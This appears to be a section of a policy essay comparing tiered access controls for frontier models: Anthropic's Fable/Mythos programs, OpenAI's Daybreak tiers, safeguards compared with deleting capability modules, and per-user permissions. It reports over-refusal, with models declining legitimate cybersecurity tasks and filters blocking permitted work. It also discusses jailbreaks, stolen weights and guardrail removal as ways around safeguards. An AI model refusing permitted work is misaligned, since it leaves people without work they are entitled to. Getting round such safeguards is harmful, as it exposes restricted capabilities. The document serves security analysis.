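Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but handle restricted requests differently. Fable's safeguards pass these requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed later in the autumn and also share one underlying model.

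Vetted users apply through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the cybersecurity program covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the cybersecurity program.

Roland and colleagues criticise tiered access for forcing a choice between a model's full capabilities and a model that is weaker at everything. That criticism applies less to the life sciences program, which relaxes only the biology safeguards. With two programs, there are four possible access profiles: neither, biology only, cybersecurity only, or both. A Chinese Wall would forbid having both, but Anthropic doesn't say that members of one program can't join the other.

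Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from a capability without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. This is close to least privilege, because the customer gets a specific service instead of free use of the model behind it. Brewer and Nash allow for a similar arrangement, in which users may run only certain programs and each program may open only certain files.

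The closest thing to a rule about user history is Anthropic's default of keeping data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists abuse spread over several requests as one of the things this retention is meant to catch. Thirty days is too short to enforce a Chinese Wall, but enforcing one would take much less data. For GRAM, four yes-or-no entries per user would show which modules each person had used, without storing any conversations.

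Customers object to data retention, and Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage. This protects confidential work, but if a person used the models through two employers, each employer would hold only part of that person's history.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI's access program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from a general model for approved defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models with extra cybersecurity training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each model carried out in an internal test:

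| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without outer filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned to refuse these requests. On the standard form of a separate exploit-writing test, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber. The low completion rates in the table therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, and the capability is in the same weights that ordinary customers use.

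OpenAI vets Daybreak users by checking their identity and requiring legal statements about how they will use the models. It also monitors users and, since September, has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. These checks would also be necessary for a Chinese Wall, because a person could otherwise open a second account with no history.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI released it in September with restricted cyber capabilities. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra refused every task on one benchmark, even with Daybreak Blue access.

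The main change since October is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November for selected Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model, so it resembles a branched copy with extra training in one domain. But the shared starting point already had much of the capability. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3 per cent on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, and Astra scored 32 per cent.

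OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to leave alone any system that its user has not authorised it to test. Without special instructions, it stayed within these limits in 99.93 per cent of tests, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This applies least privilege to the model as well as the user, because even a vetted, well-meaning researcher can do damage if the model attacks the wrong computer.

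The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain the restrictions leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is fair for any access rule that covers only some of the available models, including a rule based on removable modules.

### Safeguards compared with removal

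Safeguards can make finer distinctions than removable modules. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities in source code but not write programs that exploit them. Both tasks need much of the same knowledge, so deleting a cybersecurity module would probably damage both. A developer can also adjust safeguards without training a new model. Anthropic's latest biology safeguards interfere with harmless elementary and medical questions 85 per cent less often than those it launched with Fable 5.

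Fine distinctions are hard to enforce accurately, though. Anthropic accepts that its filters will block some legitimate cybersecurity work. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The safeguards presumably explain the gap, since the two models have the same weights.

Restricting access to a module and deleting it differ more when a control fails. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a serious way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. But a jailbreak would expose everything reserved for Mythos users, and a thief who copied the weights wouldn't need one. If Anthropic had deleted a module from the public version, a jailbreak of that version would reach only what the core had learned. A thief would still get everything by stealing the laboratory's full version.

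A developer could use both methods. It would give the public a model without the virology module and let vetted laboratories use the module, while monitoring them and recording which other modules they had used. Safeguards on the public version would still be useful against anything the core model could work out without the module.

### Permissions for each user's data

Companies have a similar problem with their own documents. A hospital might want one assistant for all its staff, even though its pharmacists are not allowed to read psychiatric notes and its receptionists are not allowed to read test results. The assistant would need a separate set of permissions for each user.

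Siddiqui and colleagues describe one approach, information-flow control, in which a system attaches a security label to each piece of text in the prompt and works out a label for the answer from the text that influenced it. If an answer draws on a cardiology record and a psychiatric note, a strict system would show it only to someone with permission to read both. This can give firm guarantees, but only if the labels are right, and measuring how much each document influenced an answer can take more computation than writing the answer. A system could avoid this measurement by assuming that every document in the prompt influenced the answer, but it would then withhold some harmless answers.

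These permissions don't replace a Chinese Wall, which can forbid combining information even when each part is allowed separately. Under these permissions, a doctor who may read both records may also see an answer that combines them.

Training a model on documents makes permissions for them harder to enforce. If a hospital trains one model on records from ten departments, any answer might draw on any department's records, so a strict system would let only people with all ten permissions use it. With a module for each department, the hospital could serve all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of permissions from one collection of modules. GRAM wouldn't meet a strict standard, because its core also learns from restricted text. LoRA adapters leave the base model untouched, but combining four of them made the model much worse at general text. FlexOlmo avoids both problems, but its model is larger and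 takes more computation to run.

Keeping the records out of training would be simpler for most hospitals. The system can check a user's permissions before it fetches a document, so the model receives only documents the user could open directly.
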